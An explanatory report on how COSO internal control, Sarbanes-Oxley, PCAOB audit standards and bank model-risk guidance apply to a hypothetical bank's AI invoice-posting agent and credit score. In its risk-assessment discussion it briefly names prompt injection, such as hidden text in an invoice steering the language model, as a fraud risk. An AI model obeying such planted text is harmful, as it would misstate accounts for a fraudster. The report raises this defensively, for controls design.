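# Internal control, model risk and audit rules for AI in core business processes

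## How internal control, model risk management and auditing work

Internal control, model risk management and external auditing are three systems of rules and practices that keep a company's records and decisions reliable. Internal control is the broadest and covers all the checks, approvals and reconciliations a company uses to catch mistakes in its own work. Model risk management is used mainly by banks, which rely on statistical models to lend and set prices and need a way to notice when a model is wrong. In an external audit, an outside accounting firm examines the published accounts and, at larger US listed companies, the controls behind them. The main US texts date from 2002 to 2013, well before companies began using generative AI (models that produce text, code or other content in response to instructions) for bookkeeping.

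A hypothetical bank listed in the United States has $80 billion in assets and $6 billion of publicly held shares. Its accounts-payable department receives 200,000 supplier invoices a year, averaging $4,000 each, for a total of $800 million. An AI agent (a system that carries out several steps and acts on other systems with little human input) processes them. It reads each invoice, matches it to its purchase order and delivery record, compares price and quantity, chooses the ledger account and accounting period, and posts the entry. Invoices it cannot match go to a clerk. The agent runs on a large language model that the bank rents from an outside supplier.

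The same bank uses a credit score in its lending. Its own staff trained a machine-learning model on past borrowers' repayment records, and the model turns an applicant's data into a probability of default. This is an older kind of AI. It produces only a number, and the same applicant data gives the same number until somebody retrains the model.

### The five components of internal control

Most US companies judge their controls against *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), published by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body that five accounting, finance and auditing associations fund. The framework defines internal control as a process that the board, managers and other staff carry out to provide reasonable assurance that the organisation operates well, reports reliably and complies with the law. Internal control over financial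 reporting (ICFR) is the part that covers the reliability of the published accounts.

COSO divides the process into five components. The control environment consists of the standards, reporting lines and incentives that the other components depend on. At the bank, it includes whether a named person is accountable for what the agent posts, and whether the head of accounts payable could delay the agent's launch without harming their own career. Risk assessment means setting clear objectives, working out what could go wrong, including fraud, and repeating the assessment when circumstances change. Replacing clerks with an agent is such a change, so a competent team would ask, for example, whether a fraudster could hide text in an invoice to steer the language model.

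Control activities are the checks themselves. People carry out some of them, as when a manager approves every payment above $50,000. Software carries out others on its own, such as blocking any payment that matches no purchase order, and these are called automated controls. Control activities also include segregation of duties, which prevents, for example, the employee who adds a supplier to the system from approving that supplier's bills. General IT controls govern who can access and change the systems that run the automated controls. Without them, any programmer could switch off the payment block unnoticed.

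The information and communication component covers getting good data to whoever needs it. The agent can only match an invoice if the warehouse records the delivery, and a clerk who notices strange postings needs someone to report them to. Monitoring activities test whether the other controls work, for example through a monthly review of a batch of the agent's entries or a periodic internal audit.

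The five components contain 17 principles. To conclude that internal control is effective, management has to find that each component and relevant principle is both "present" (it exists in the design) and "functioning" (it still works in daily practice). The five components also have to work together, and a major deficiency in any one of them rules out a favourable conclusion. COSO prescribes almost no specific controls and leaves the choice to management's judgment, which allowed its 2026 guidance to apply the same framework to generative AI. COSO acknowledges that even an effective system can fail through poor judgment, simple mistakes, collusion between employees, or a senior manager who overrides it.

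### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

COSO's framework has no legal force of its own. The duty to have working controls and to report on them comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302, reproduced in *Corporate responsibility for financial reports* on the US government's govinfo site, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify in each annual and quarterly report that they have reviewed it and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. At the example bank, their certification covers the agent's 200,000 postings as fully as it covered the clerks'.

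Section 404 adds two yearly duties. Under 404(a), management assesses whether ICFR was effective at the end of the financial year and publishes the result. Under 404(b), whose wording is also on govinfo, the audit firm must attest to and report on that assessment, as part of the same engagement as the audit of the accounts. (An attestation is a formal opinion on somebody else's statement.)

Smaller and younger companies are exempt from the second duty. Emerging growth companies are exempt, and a newly listed company with revenue under $1.235 billion can keep that status for about five years. Section 404(c), in FindLaw's *Management assessment of internal controls*, also exempts any company that is neither a "large accelerated filer" nor an "accelerated filer". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, uses these size classes to set reporting duties. A company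 currently falls outside both if the public holds less than $75 million of its shares, or less than $700 million when its revenue is under $100 million.

The SEC may soon widen the exemption considerably. The SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) sets out a proposal of 19 May 2026 to abolish the middle class of filers and keep the attestation only for large accelerated filers. Their threshold would rise from $700 million to $2 billion of publicly held shares, and a company would have to exceed it two years running and have reported for at least 60 months. In the SEC's data on 5,976 companies, 19.2 percent would qualify as large accelerated filers, down from 35.4 percent. The best argument for the change is that those companies account for 93.5 percent of the total value of publicly held shares, so most investors' money would stay under the stricter rule.

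The effect looks larger when counted by company. The SEC estimates that 26.7 percent of registrants would become exempt from the attestation, according to *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Management's assessment would remain compulsory for every public company, according to *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*, by the accounting firm Weaver. The comment period closed on 20 July 2026, according to CFA Institute (2026), an association of investment professionals, and the rule was still a proposal at the end of October.

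The example bank, with $6 billion of public shares, would keep its attestation if it has reported for long enough. A company a quarter of its size that used the same agent for its invoices would still have an auditor for its accounts, but nobody outside the company would have to give an opinion on whether its controls over the agent worked.

### How an auditor selects, tests and grades controls

The procedure comes from *AS 2201* (2007), the standard for audits of internal control set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. (An amended version, which changes one paragraph on planning and adds a new paragraph, takes effect on 15 December 2026.) The auditor works from the top down, starting with the financial statements as a whole and moving to company-wide controls, such as the audit committee's oversight. The auditor then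 turns to the accounts and disclosures that could contain a material misstatement, meaning an error large or important enough to matter to investors.

For each of those accounts, the auditor identifies the assertions at risk. An assertion is an implied claim about a line in the accounts: that the items exist, that none are missing, that the amounts are right, that the company holds the rights or owes the debts, and that the presentation is proper. Supplier invoices feed two accounts at the bank, operating expenses and accounts payable. The auditor then asks what could go wrong. The agent might post an invoice for goods that never arrived, which is a failure of existence. It might not post December's late invoices until January, which would make the year-end debts incomplete. Or it might record a software purchase as an expense this year when the accounting rules require the bank to record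 an asset and spread the cost over several years.

A walkthrough usually comes next. The auditor follows a single invoice from its arrival to the ledger, using the same documents and systems as the staff, and asks people at each step what they do and why. The auditor then uses the walkthrough to choose which controls to test. If two controls address the same risk, testing one may be enough, and the auditor can leave out any control whose failure could not plausibly lead to a material misstatement.

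Testing then covers both design and operating effectiveness. A control's design is effective if the control would prevent or catch a material error when competent people with the proper authority operate it exactly as written. Its operation is effective if it worked as designed throughout the period. Suppose the bank's only check on the agent is that a clerk reviews every posting above $25,000. If invoices average $4,000, most of the money may never come before the clerk, so the design is poor however diligent the clerk is. If the bank lowers the limit to $2,000 but the clerk approves whole screens of entries without opening any, the design may be sound, but the control is not operating effectively.

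The PCAOB ranks four ways to test a control's operating effectiveness, from weakest evidence to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control to see whether it gives the same result. Asking people is never enough alone. The riskier the control, the more evidence the auditor needs, and the risk rises with the control's complexity, the judgment it requires and any recent changes. Automation normally lowers the risk if the general IT controls work. Auditors may also "benchmark" an automated control, which means that once they have established that it works, they can rely on that result in later years with little new testing, as long as they can show that nobody has changed the program.

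Two further rules matter for AI. An auditor can call a control effective even if it does not work every time. The auditor must also test the control directly, because the accounts may be free of errors by luck even if the control failed. It is harder to determine how many items the auditor must examine, and whether a sample of an AI agent's work supports the same inference as a sample of a clerk's.

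Auditors grade the control problems they find by severity. A deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not allow staff, in their normal work, to prevent or detect misstatements in time. A significant deficiency is serious enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting. A material weakness is a deficiency, or several together, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected in time.

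The grade depends on how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be, not on whether one has happened. Suppose the bank's auditor treats $40 million as material, which is 5 percent of the $800 million the agent posts in a year, or 10,000 average invoices. Clerks' random errors would rarely add up to that much, because some overstate expenses and others understate them. But an agent that wrongly books a whole category of software purchases as expenses overstates expenses every time, so the total can grow quickly. The auditor would then look for a compensating control, another check that would have caught the problem. A monthly comparison of each department's spending with its budget might suffice if it is precise enough to reveal an error well below $40 million, but a quick look at the bank's total costs would not.

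If a company has even one material weakness, management must call ICFR ineffective and the auditor must issue an adverse opinion on it. The accounts may still be right. Auditors often correct the errors, or do extra work until they are satisfied, and then sign a clean opinion on the accounts alongside the adverse one on the controls.

### Model risk management as SR 11-7 set it up

Banks had a second discipline, model risk management, for their quantitative models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which became known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The guidance defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Model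 risk is the harm that can follow from decisions based on a model's output. It arises mainly because the model is wrong, or because people use a sound model for a purpose it does not suit or without understanding its limits.

The central idea is effective challenge, meaning critical review by informed people who have no stake in the model and can get it changed. The two agencies held that it depends on incentives, competence and influence, and a lack of any one undermines it. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the model's launch has the wrong incentives, one who cannot follow the mathematics lacks competence, and an able, independent reviewer whose reports nobody reads has no influence.

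The agencies organized three areas of work around that idea. The first was development, which began with a written statement of the model's purpose and then covered the choice of method, data quality, testing and documentation. Because every model is a simplification, developers were also expected to allow for uncertainty, for instance by adjusting the results in a cautious direction.

Validation is the assessment of whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. The agencies generally expected people who neither built nor used the model to do it, and to cover inputs, calculations and reports, for models from outside suppliers as much as for the bank's own. Validation combines a check of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. For the bank's credit score, the check of conceptual soundness would examine why the developers chose those variables and whether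 their data include any loans from a recession. Ongoing monitoring would detect that the bank has started lending to self-employed applicants, who barely appear in the training data. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with events. If the model gave a group of borrowers a 2 percent chance of default within a year and 3 percent defaulted, the validators would have to explain the difference, but they would have to wait a year to measure it. The agencies expected a review of each model at least once a year.

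The remaining part was governance. The board was to keep total model risk within limits it could tolerate. The bank was to keep an inventory of its models and document each one in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to follow. Internal audit was to judge whether the whole arrangement worked.

Banks built large departments around SR 11-7, but on 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and the three elements of validation but does not cover generative or agentic AI.

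### Which rules cover which system, and who does the checking

The bank's two AI systems therefore sit under different rules.

| | Invoice agent | Credit score |
|---|---|---|
| COSO framework and Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes: the agent creates entries in the ledger | Yes, where the score feeds the estimate of loan losses in the accounts |
| SR 11-7, until 17 April 2026 | Doubtful: its main output is a posting, and a "model" had to produce quantitative estimates | Yes |
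| SR 26-2, since 17 April 2026 | No: agentic AI is out of scope, and the bank decides which controls are suitable | Yes, as non-generative AI |
| External audit | Yes, through tests of the controls and of the accounts | Yes, where the score affects the accounts |

Oddly, the more predictable system, the credit score, falls under model risk management, which bankers developed specifically for models, while the system with more variable output depends on accounting rules and the bank's own policies. This gap in oversight is smaller than it looks for accounting, because internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) covers anything that could materially misstate the accounts, whatever the technology. It is wider for an agent whose errors harm customers or operations without materially affecting the accounts.

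Four groups check this work, and the word "auditor" causes much confusion between them. Management is responsible for the controls. It chooses and operates them, assesses them each year and signs the assessment. In a bank, the staff who validate models are also employees, but they should be independent of the developers.

Internal audit is the company's own independent review function. It examines whether controls and model risk management work as management believes, and it should not run the controls or build the models. The external auditor is an outside firm that gives investors an opinion. It can use some of the internal auditors' work, and more of it when they are competent and objective and the control is low-risk, but the opinion remains the firm's own. Under the PCAOB's definitions, the external auditor's procedures are not part of the company's controls, so the bank cannot defend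 a lack of checks on the agent by saying the auditor would have found the errors.

An examiner is a government official who inspects banks for a supervisor such as the Federal Reserve. Examiners mainly check whether a bank is safe, sound and following the law, so they may review a lending model even if it has no effect on this year's accounts. Their findings on a particular bank are mostly confidential, while the external auditor's report is public.

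### Where generative AI strains the rules

Auditors trust automated controls because ordinary software does the same thing every time. A language model usually samples each word according to its probability, so it can assign the same invoice to different ledger accounts on different runs. Engineers can reduce this variation by making the model always choose the most probable word, but a trivial difference in an invoice's layout may still change the outcome. If an auditor re-performs the agent's match and gets a different answer, it is not obvious whether the difference is a control failure or normal variation.

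Frequent changes to an agent are a related difficulty. Suppliers of language models release new versions several times a year, and a bank's own staff may rewrite the agent's instructions in an afternoon. Benchmarking depends on the program being unchanged since the last full test. An annual review makes sense for a credit-scoring model that stays unchanged for a year, but an agent might have had four underlying models in that time.

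Language models are also hard to inspect. The bank's validators can list the variables in a credit score and measure the effect of each, but nobody can tell from an agent's billions of numerical parameters why an invoice went to one account and not another. The agent can write out a reason if asked, but that reason is more output from the same model and may not describe how it reached the answer. The rules on operating effectiveness are also hard to apply to an agent. The auditor must consider whether "the person performing the control" has the necessary authority and competence. The bank can cover authority reasonably well by restricting what the agent has permission to do. Evidence of competence comes from test results, which apply to a particular version of the model on a particular kind of invoice.

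Finally, the bank did not build the model and cannot see inside it. Banks have bought credit models and accounting software for decades, and supervisors have long expected them to validate what they buy. The 2026 guidance acknowledges that a vendor may withhold code, data and methods. Language models make the problem harder because the supplier may decide when to update a model that runs on its own computers, whereas a bank generally decides when to update accounting software it has bought. The bank's controls over changes to its own systems do not extend to the supplier's.

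## The view that existing control frameworks already cover AI

Most bodies that write or interpret corporate accounting rules think generative AI requires more careful use of COSO's 2013 framework, but not a new framework. COSO itself takes this position, as do associations that fund it and the largest audit firms. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026) explains the position in the most detail. COSO commissioned this guidance and released it on 23 February 2026. Its five authors are three accounting professors, a managing director at the audit firm EY and a finance director at Meta.

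### The case for keeping the framework

This view relies on the freedom COSO's principles give management to choose how to meet them. One principle requires clear structure, authority and responsibility. Thirty years ago, a bank could meet it by authorizing a particular clerk to post invoices up to a set amount. Today, it can do so by naming a manager who answers for everything an AI agent posts. COSO wrote in its 2013 framework that the principles "do not change with the application of technology", though technology affects how a company designs and runs its controls. When it announced the new guidance, COSO (2026) repeated that the purpose of internal control stays the same, and told companies to apply the principles with "renewed rigor, clarity, and traceability".

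The framework has already lasted through one large change in technology. COSO wrote the original in 1992, kept its five components in the 2013 revision, and later applied them to robotic process automation, which uses software bots that follow fixed rules to do repetitive office work. Emett and colleagues see generative AI as a further case for the framework, but they warn that, unlike these bots, a generative model produces varying output and can shape a company's judgements as well as its clerical work.

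A further practical argument is that management has to reach one conclusion about its internal control over financial reporting. At the example bank, an invoice may pass through a language model, ordinary accounting software and a clerk before it reaches the ledger. Under a separate framework for AI, management would have to judge this one process by two standards and then find a way to combine the results.

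The audit firms broadly agree. KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) had already advised finance executives to find out which AI tools their reporting depends on and then adapt their existing controls. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends treating the new guidance as "building on the 2013 framework, not as a prescriptive rulebook". *AI for ICFR* (Elggren, Qiu and Norton, 2026), written for the accounting firm Crowe, also concludes that AI changes how organisations apply the framework without replacing it.

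Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of finance chiefs and controllers, is one of COSO's five sponsors. FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* calls COSO's framework and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act "sound", but says they were not designed for AI systems that make, influence or validate reporting decisions. A committee of FEI members wrote an AI framework consistent with COSO's, which FEI sells for $195. The committee recommends that companies test an AI system's results rather than trying to audit its inner workings. Aaron Anderson, one of the contributors, said that AI leaves management's responsibility for controls unchanged but "does change how we earn comfort over them".

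These supporters have a stake in keeping the existing framework. An EY managing director helped write the guidance, Deloitte offers advice on applying it, and FEI helps fund COSO. Their argument may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence for it than agreement from people without such a stake.

### Five characteristics and eight capabilities

Emett and colleagues start with five characteristics of generative AI that should shape any control over it. Its output is probabilistic and can be "confidently wrong", so staff should treat each output as a claim to check. It changes often, so risk assessment and monitoring should be continuous or nearly so. It scales easily, which means its errors do too. It is also easy to adopt, so a company needs controls over who may build and use such tools, including "shadow AI", which staff use without formal approval. The fifth is an opportunity,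 since generative AI can help check generative AI, for instance when a second model cross-checks the first.

The paper sorts uses of generative AI into eight capability types according to what the system does, because products and suppliers change too fast to be a useful basis for controls.

| Capability type | Example | A risk the authors list |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Reading the fields on a supplier's invoice | Misread fields on poor scans |
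| Data transformation and integration | Putting several systems' product categories into one scheme | A mapping error that silently corrupts data |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Matching invoices to purchase orders | Staff gradually loosening the limits on automatic posting |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Running a reconciliation and assigning the follow-up work | Routing that breaks segregation of duties |
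| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Predicting cash flow | Outdated sources, or too much trust in the result |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Scanning transactions for anomalies | So many alerts that staff miss the real ones |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Condensing a new regulation for compliance staff | Omitted or stale sources |
| Human–AI collaboration | Writing code that a programmer then reviews | Staff entering sensitive data |

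The bank's invoice agent combines at least three of these types, because it extracts data, processes transactions and carries out several steps with little human input. This is a limitation of the scheme. KPMG warns in *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) that a company assessing one capability at a time can miss risks that appear only across the whole process, such as the loss of information during a handoff. Suppose the bank's agent correctly reads an invoice for 10,000 euros and matches the number 10,000 to an order in euros, but passes the amount to the ledger without the currency. Extraction and matching both pass their tests, but the ledger shows $10,000. KPMG recommends tracing the process from end to end after the capability review, much as an auditor does in a walkthrough.

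### What the principles require in daily practice

Emett and colleagues explain what each of the 17 COSO principles involves for generative AI. Every tool should have a named owner with both the authority to change it and accountability for the results. At the bank this might be the head of accounts payable. But if only the IT department can switch the agent off, that manager is accountable without having the authority.

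The advice on settings matters most for accounting. An agent's behaviour depends on its prompt (the standing instructions, usually in plain language), on numerical thresholds and on the sources it can search. Someone with no programming skills can rewrite a prompt. The advice is therefore that companies treat prompts, thresholds and search connections as controlled settings, each with a version history, formal approval and a way to restore the previous version. Suppose an analyst at the bank adds the sentence "treat all software subscriptions as operating expenses" to the agent's instructions. In conventional accounting software, a programmer would have changed the code, and somebody else would have tested and approved the change. The new sentence can affect the accounts just as much, so it should go through the same steps.

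Segregation of duties carries over in much the same way. Whoever configures the agent should not be able to approve or review its output. An analyst with both powers could loosen the settings to let a friend's false invoices through, then clear any that still reached human review. The paper lists malicious configuration changes among the fraud scenarios to consider, alongside forged documents and prompts that manipulate the model.

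They also expect detailed records wherever an AI system has a significant effect. A company should be able to retrieve the prompts, outputs, model version, parameters and any additional tools the system used, a record they call an AI "bill of materials". The bank could use it to establish that version 3 of the agent's instructions was in force on 14 March and that the agent posted a given invoice to office supplies. The record would not explain why the model chose that account, but a reviewer could use it to find every other invoice the agent handled under the same version, which is often more urgent after an error.

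Under the principle on significant change, a company should reassess risks before a change affects its operations, including when the change comes from a supplier. Before assessing any of these risks, the company should ask whether the task needs generative AI. Conventional software can compare the price on an invoice with the price on an order, and it does this arithmetic the same way every time. If the bank used the language model only to read invoices and propose a ledger account, it would have much less variable output to control.

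### When a company relies on AI

The evidence a company needs depends on whether it relies on the AI. Emett and colleagues define reliance as management depending on an AI system's output "as part of the evidence" that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works in practice. In their example, management relies on AI if the system matches journal entries, the individual records that make up a ledger, to their supporting documents and a manager approves the posting using only the AI's output. Management isn't relying on the AI if it suggests matches but the person responsible for the control redoes the matching, for all the entries or a sample, and documents the review.

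A bank may be relying on an AI agent even when a person approves the entry. It depends on whether that person looked at anything besides the agent's output. If a clerk sees a screen reading "invoice matches order, score 0.97" and clicks "approve", the bank is relying on the agent, but not if the clerk first compares the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record.

A company that relies on AI has to meet the usual evidence standards for financial reporting controls. Under this view, it needs a documented prompt, configuration and model version, a clear reason for the choice of sample, a record of how staff resolved exceptions, and enough retained evidence to support the control. If the company does not rely on the AI, proportionately less evidence is acceptable, which gives companies an incentive to classify their controls as non-reliant.

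The sampling option makes the line less clear than it looks. If the clerk redoes 500 matches out of 200,000, the other 199,500 postings still rest on the agent's work and on an inference from the sample. Whether a sample of an AI system's output can support that inference is a separate statistical question. The definition also concerns controls, and FEI distinguishes AI within a process from AI that a company depends on as a control. The bank's agent could create every posting while management relied entirely on a monthly comparison of spending with budgets, done by people on a spreadsheet. Under the definition, the bank would not be relying on AI, yet the agent could still misstate the accounts.

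### The auto-posting example, worked through at the bank

The paper describes a reconciliation agent that posts entries without human approval only if its match confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the item triggers no policy exceptions. All other items go to a queue for human review, with enough context for the reviewer to decide. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, logged evidence and a sample of postings after the change. The company also checks regularly for changes in the model's behaviour. The paper gives no figures for these controls, so those below are hypothetical.

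The bank first has to set the threshold. The agent gives each match a score between 0 and 1, and the bank needs to know how often matches at each score are wrong. It runs the agent on 10,000 past invoices whose correct treatment its accountants have already settled. Of these, 8,000 score at least 0.95, and 80 of the 8,000 are wrong. Another 1,000 score between 0.90 and 0.95, and 100 of those are wrong. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent would post 160,000 of the year's 200,000 invoices and get about 1,600 wrong. At the average of $4,000 an invoice, the errors would come to $6.4 million even if none of them offset each other, far below the $40 million the auditor treats as material. The clerks would review the remaining 40,000 invoices, or about 160 each working day.

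The managers will soon want to lower the threshold to 0.90. That would halve the clerks' queue and raise the overall error rate only from 1 to 2 percent, but one in ten of the invoices newly released from human review would be wrong. Emett and colleagues call this risk "threshold creep", and it is the reason for requiring several people to approve any change to the threshold. At the bank, the head of accounts payable and the financial controller might both have to sign, based on the test results rather than the shorter queue.

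Policy exceptions cover errors that the score misses. A high score shows only that the agent was usually right on invoices with similar scores in the test. An agent that wrongly books software purchases as expenses may do so with scores of 0.99. If the 1,600 wrong postings were all software invoices averaging $30,000, the error rate would still be 1 percent, but the misstatement would be $48 million, which is material. A fixed rule that sends every software invoice to a clerk would add only six or seven a day to the queue. But the risk assessment must have identified software as a risk beforehand for the rule to exist.

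The review queue is useful only if clerks see the invoice, the order, the delivery record and the reason the agent did not post. If they see only a low score and a suggested account, they will tend to accept the suggestion. The example does not show how often clerks catch errors even when they have good information.

If the bank lowers the threshold to 0.90 and then checks 200 postings at random, only about 22 will come from the group that clerks used to review. The bank would learn more about the effect of the change by drawing the whole sample from that group.

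Monitoring has to deal with changes that nobody at the bank made. If the supplier releases a new version of the model that gives higher scores, the agent posts more invoices, and a score of 0.95 no longer means what it did in the test. Nobody has to approve this change if the example's approval rule applies only to the threshold, which stays at 0.95. The bank could notice the change by tracking the share of invoices posted automatically and the number that staff later reverse. Emett and colleagues include reversal rates among their suggested measures, and they also want companies to control model versions as strictly as thresholds.

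Most of these controls have older equivalents. The queue is an exceptions report, the joint approval is ordinary change control, and the sample is re-performance. The threshold resembles a clerk's approval limit, but it is newer. Anyone can check whether an invoice exceeds a limit in dollars, while the agent's limit is a score whose meaning comes entirely from the bank's tests, so the control is only as good as those tests.

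In one of the guidance's cases, an AI system estimated expenses for which invoices had not yet arrived. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system failed to record the monthly expense. The accounting team found the omission during its usual month-end comparison of actual and expected figures. The case supports the view that existing controls cover AI, because a conventional control caught the error, but the omission still delayed the monthly close and contributed to an adjustment the following month.

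In the other case, a supplier's update to its text-recognition software made a contract-reading tool less accurate. The team found the problem through quarterly monitoring and restored the old version within 24 hours. But a quarterly check can leave a fault running for up to three months. The bank would process about 50,000 invoices in that time. Both cases are teaching examples that name no company and give no error rates, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it.

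### What the view's own supporters concede

KPMG stresses that the 2026 guidance is not a formally issued control framework or an update of the 2013 framework. The guidance does not set required controls or list every risk. The bank could therefore choose not to log its agent's prompts and still conclude that its internal control was effective. An auditor who disagreed would have to argue that the missing logs breached one of the 2013 principles, such as the one on relevant, quality information, or left too little evidence to test the control.

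This narrows the sense in which the framework "covers" AI, but it does not undermine the view that the 2013 principles are sufficient, because those principles keep their status whatever happens to the 2026 guidance. Every risk the agent poses still falls under some principle, but the detailed advice on what would be adequate is not binding. That advice may gain force through use. EisnerAmper, an accounting firm, expects external auditors to refer to it increasingly when they evaluate controls over AI. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs, another COSO sponsor, issued its own practice aid for auditors, as Bacudo reported in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (2026).

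COSO formally revised its 1992 framework partly because technology had grown more important, and it opened the draft to public comment, the Journal of Accountancy reported at the time. A member of its advisory council estimated that the draft mentioned technology about 199 more times than the original. COSO could therefore formally revise the framework for AI and still believe that the five components are sound. There is some demand for a common standard. In a survey by the software company Caseware, cited in Accounting Today's *COSO releases guidance on internal controls for AI*, 66 percent of respondents saw an urgent need for a globally harmonised AI framework for audit and assurance.

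Steele, Kovesdy and Hittner, three Deloitte auditors, also call for an industrywide standard in *Putting new COSO GenAI internal controls guidance into practice*, and present COSO's guidance as the answer. They report that only 25 percent of organisations have a fully implemented AI governance programme and 21 percent have a mature governance model for autonomous agents. These figures alone cannot settle whether the existing principles are adequate. A supporter of the view would say that companies have had adequate principles since 2013 and have not applied them, while a critic would blame principles that leave so much to each company.

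The other concession is more serious. In a short passage on the future, Emett and colleagues write that the definition of a control failure "may need to evolve" because generative AI is probabilistic. They expect companies to rely less on a single pass-or-fail result and more on acceptable ranges for several measures, including accuracy, data leakage, bias, explainability and how often the model changes.

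Even so, the framework's basic concepts still apply. COSO's test has always been whether a component or principle is present and functioning, with no set error rate, and under the PCAOB's standard an auditor can already call a control effective even though it sometimes fails. A 1 percent tolerance for the bank's agent would fit within both. *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*, from the Texas Society of CPAs, rightly says that the framework still applies but that companies have usually applied it to systems that are repeatable and follow defined logic. Testing methods therefore have to change more than the principles do.

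The supporters differ over how large that change is. Deloitte wants "a fundamental shift in mindset" among managers and auditors. EY's *COSO 2026 and the governance shift in AI-enabled decision-making* goes further and argues that control must now extend to how a company forms its decisions, with documentation created in the same reporting period. In the guidance itself, Emett and colleagues ask for logs and version records but set no such deadline, so EY is reading the guidance as stricter than it is.

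Tolerances also create problems that the guidance does not solve. As the software invoices showed, an agent can stay within an overall limit of 1 percent and still cause a material misstatement, so the bank would need limits by type and value of invoice. It would also have to set them before seeing the results, or management could turn a failing quarter into a passing one by widening the range. At the end of the year, management has to call its controls effective or ineffective. An agent might meet its accuracy target and miss its explainability target, and the guidance has no method for combining those results into one conclusion.

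The bank's staff could work out all of these answers under the 2013 principles, so this concession also only qualifies the view. The view would be seriously weakened only if nobody could measure an agent's error rate well enough to compare it with a tolerance, because "functioning" would then have no practical meaning for such a system.

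## The view that AI should be judged by its consequences, with few fixed rules

COSO's guidance explains at length how to apply one framework to generative AI. In April 2026, by contrast, the US federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a text that contains far fewer instructions and leaves out generative AI. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) told its examiners to focus more on what would happen if a bank's AI system failed than on how advanced the system is.

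Both texts start from the idea that the harm an AI system can do depends mostly on what the bank uses it for. If so, a uniform rule wastes reviewers' time on harmless systems, and a detailed rule goes out of date whenever the technology changes.

### What banks disliked about SR 11-7

The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, set out the complaint in a letter to the White House, *Request for Information on Regulatory Reform to Promote Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2025). The association called the principles "the right foundational building blocks" but objected to the work that banks had to do before launching even a minor tool, including documentation, validation and an independent review. It also reported that examiners interpreted the guidance inconsistently. It said some raised concerns about a bank's model governance when no model had produced a harmful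 result or seemed likely to, while nonbank lenders usually faced questions only after breaking a law.

Suppose the example bank has 300 models and a proper annual review of each takes one validator three weeks. The reviews would take 900 weeks of work a year, or about 20 validators. If 200 of the models do nothing more serious than forecast branch visitors or sort marketing emails, two thirds of the team's time goes to models that could hardly hurt the bank, and the credit score gets no more time than the visitor forecast.

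SR 11-7 allowed banks to tailor their efforts. The association acknowledged that the text expected less of a small bank with a few simple models, but argued that its individual sections were so prescriptive that little of this flexibility survived. SR 11-7 was never a binding rule, yet by the banks' own account it became uniform in practice, which counts against the idea that non-binding guidance stays flexible.

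The American Bankers Association also wanted validation guidance to focus on outcomes instead of prescribed methods, according to FindKnowDo's *Bankers Urge Principles-Based Approach to AI Regulation; Preemption of State Law*. The Bank Policy Institute (BPI), a lobby group for large banks, argued that outdated supervisory frameworks were delaying AI tools for fraud detection and cybersecurity, as FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"* reports. BPI and the Institute of International Bankers also wrote to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, warning that AI-specific checklists would divert risk managers from more critical work.

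The evidence for these claims is thin. It comes from associations whose members would save money under lighter guidance, and the Consumer Bankers Association gave no figures for the delays it blamed on SR 11-7. Examiners' findings are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't check whether they were inconsistent. BPI called for the repeal of SR 11-7, but senior model risk executives at US banks wanted to keep consistent supervision and audit of models, according to the Risk.net article *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*. These executives have an interest too, since much of their departments' standing came from SR 11-7.

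The agencies were already moving towards the banks' position. In an October 2025 proposal, they wrote that supervisors should focus on practices "likely to materially harm an institution's financial condition", a passage that appears in the Financial Services Forum's *Comment Letter on OCC Heightened Standards Proposal* (2026).

Judging by consequences can mean judging a bank by the results its models have produced, which is close to what the trade groups want when they ask examiners to look at outcomes. It can also mean judging a system by the harm it could do, which is how the OCC approaches AI. The difference is large for the credit score because defaults take a year or more to appear. A supervisor who waited for bad results would learn of a faulty score only after the bank had made a year's loans with it. Judging by potential harm avoids this delay, but someone, usually the bank itself,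 has to estimate the harm in advance.

### What SR 26-2 changed

*Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, compares the old and new guidance in detail.

| Point | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to produce quantitative estimates | Only a "complex" one; simple arithmetic and fixed-rule software with no such theory behind it do not count |
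| Model materiality | An "important consideration", with no method for judging it | Exposure and purpose together determine it |
| Timing of validation | A review of each model at least once a year | No set interval |
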